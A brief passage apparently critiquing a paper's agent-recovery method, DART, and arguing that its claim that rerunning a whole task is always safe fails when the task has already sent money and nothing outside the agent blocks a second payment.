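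If no checkpoint is safe, DART reruns the whole task. The paper describes this as always safe, but it isn't safe for a task that has already sent money unless something outside the agent prevents a second payment.
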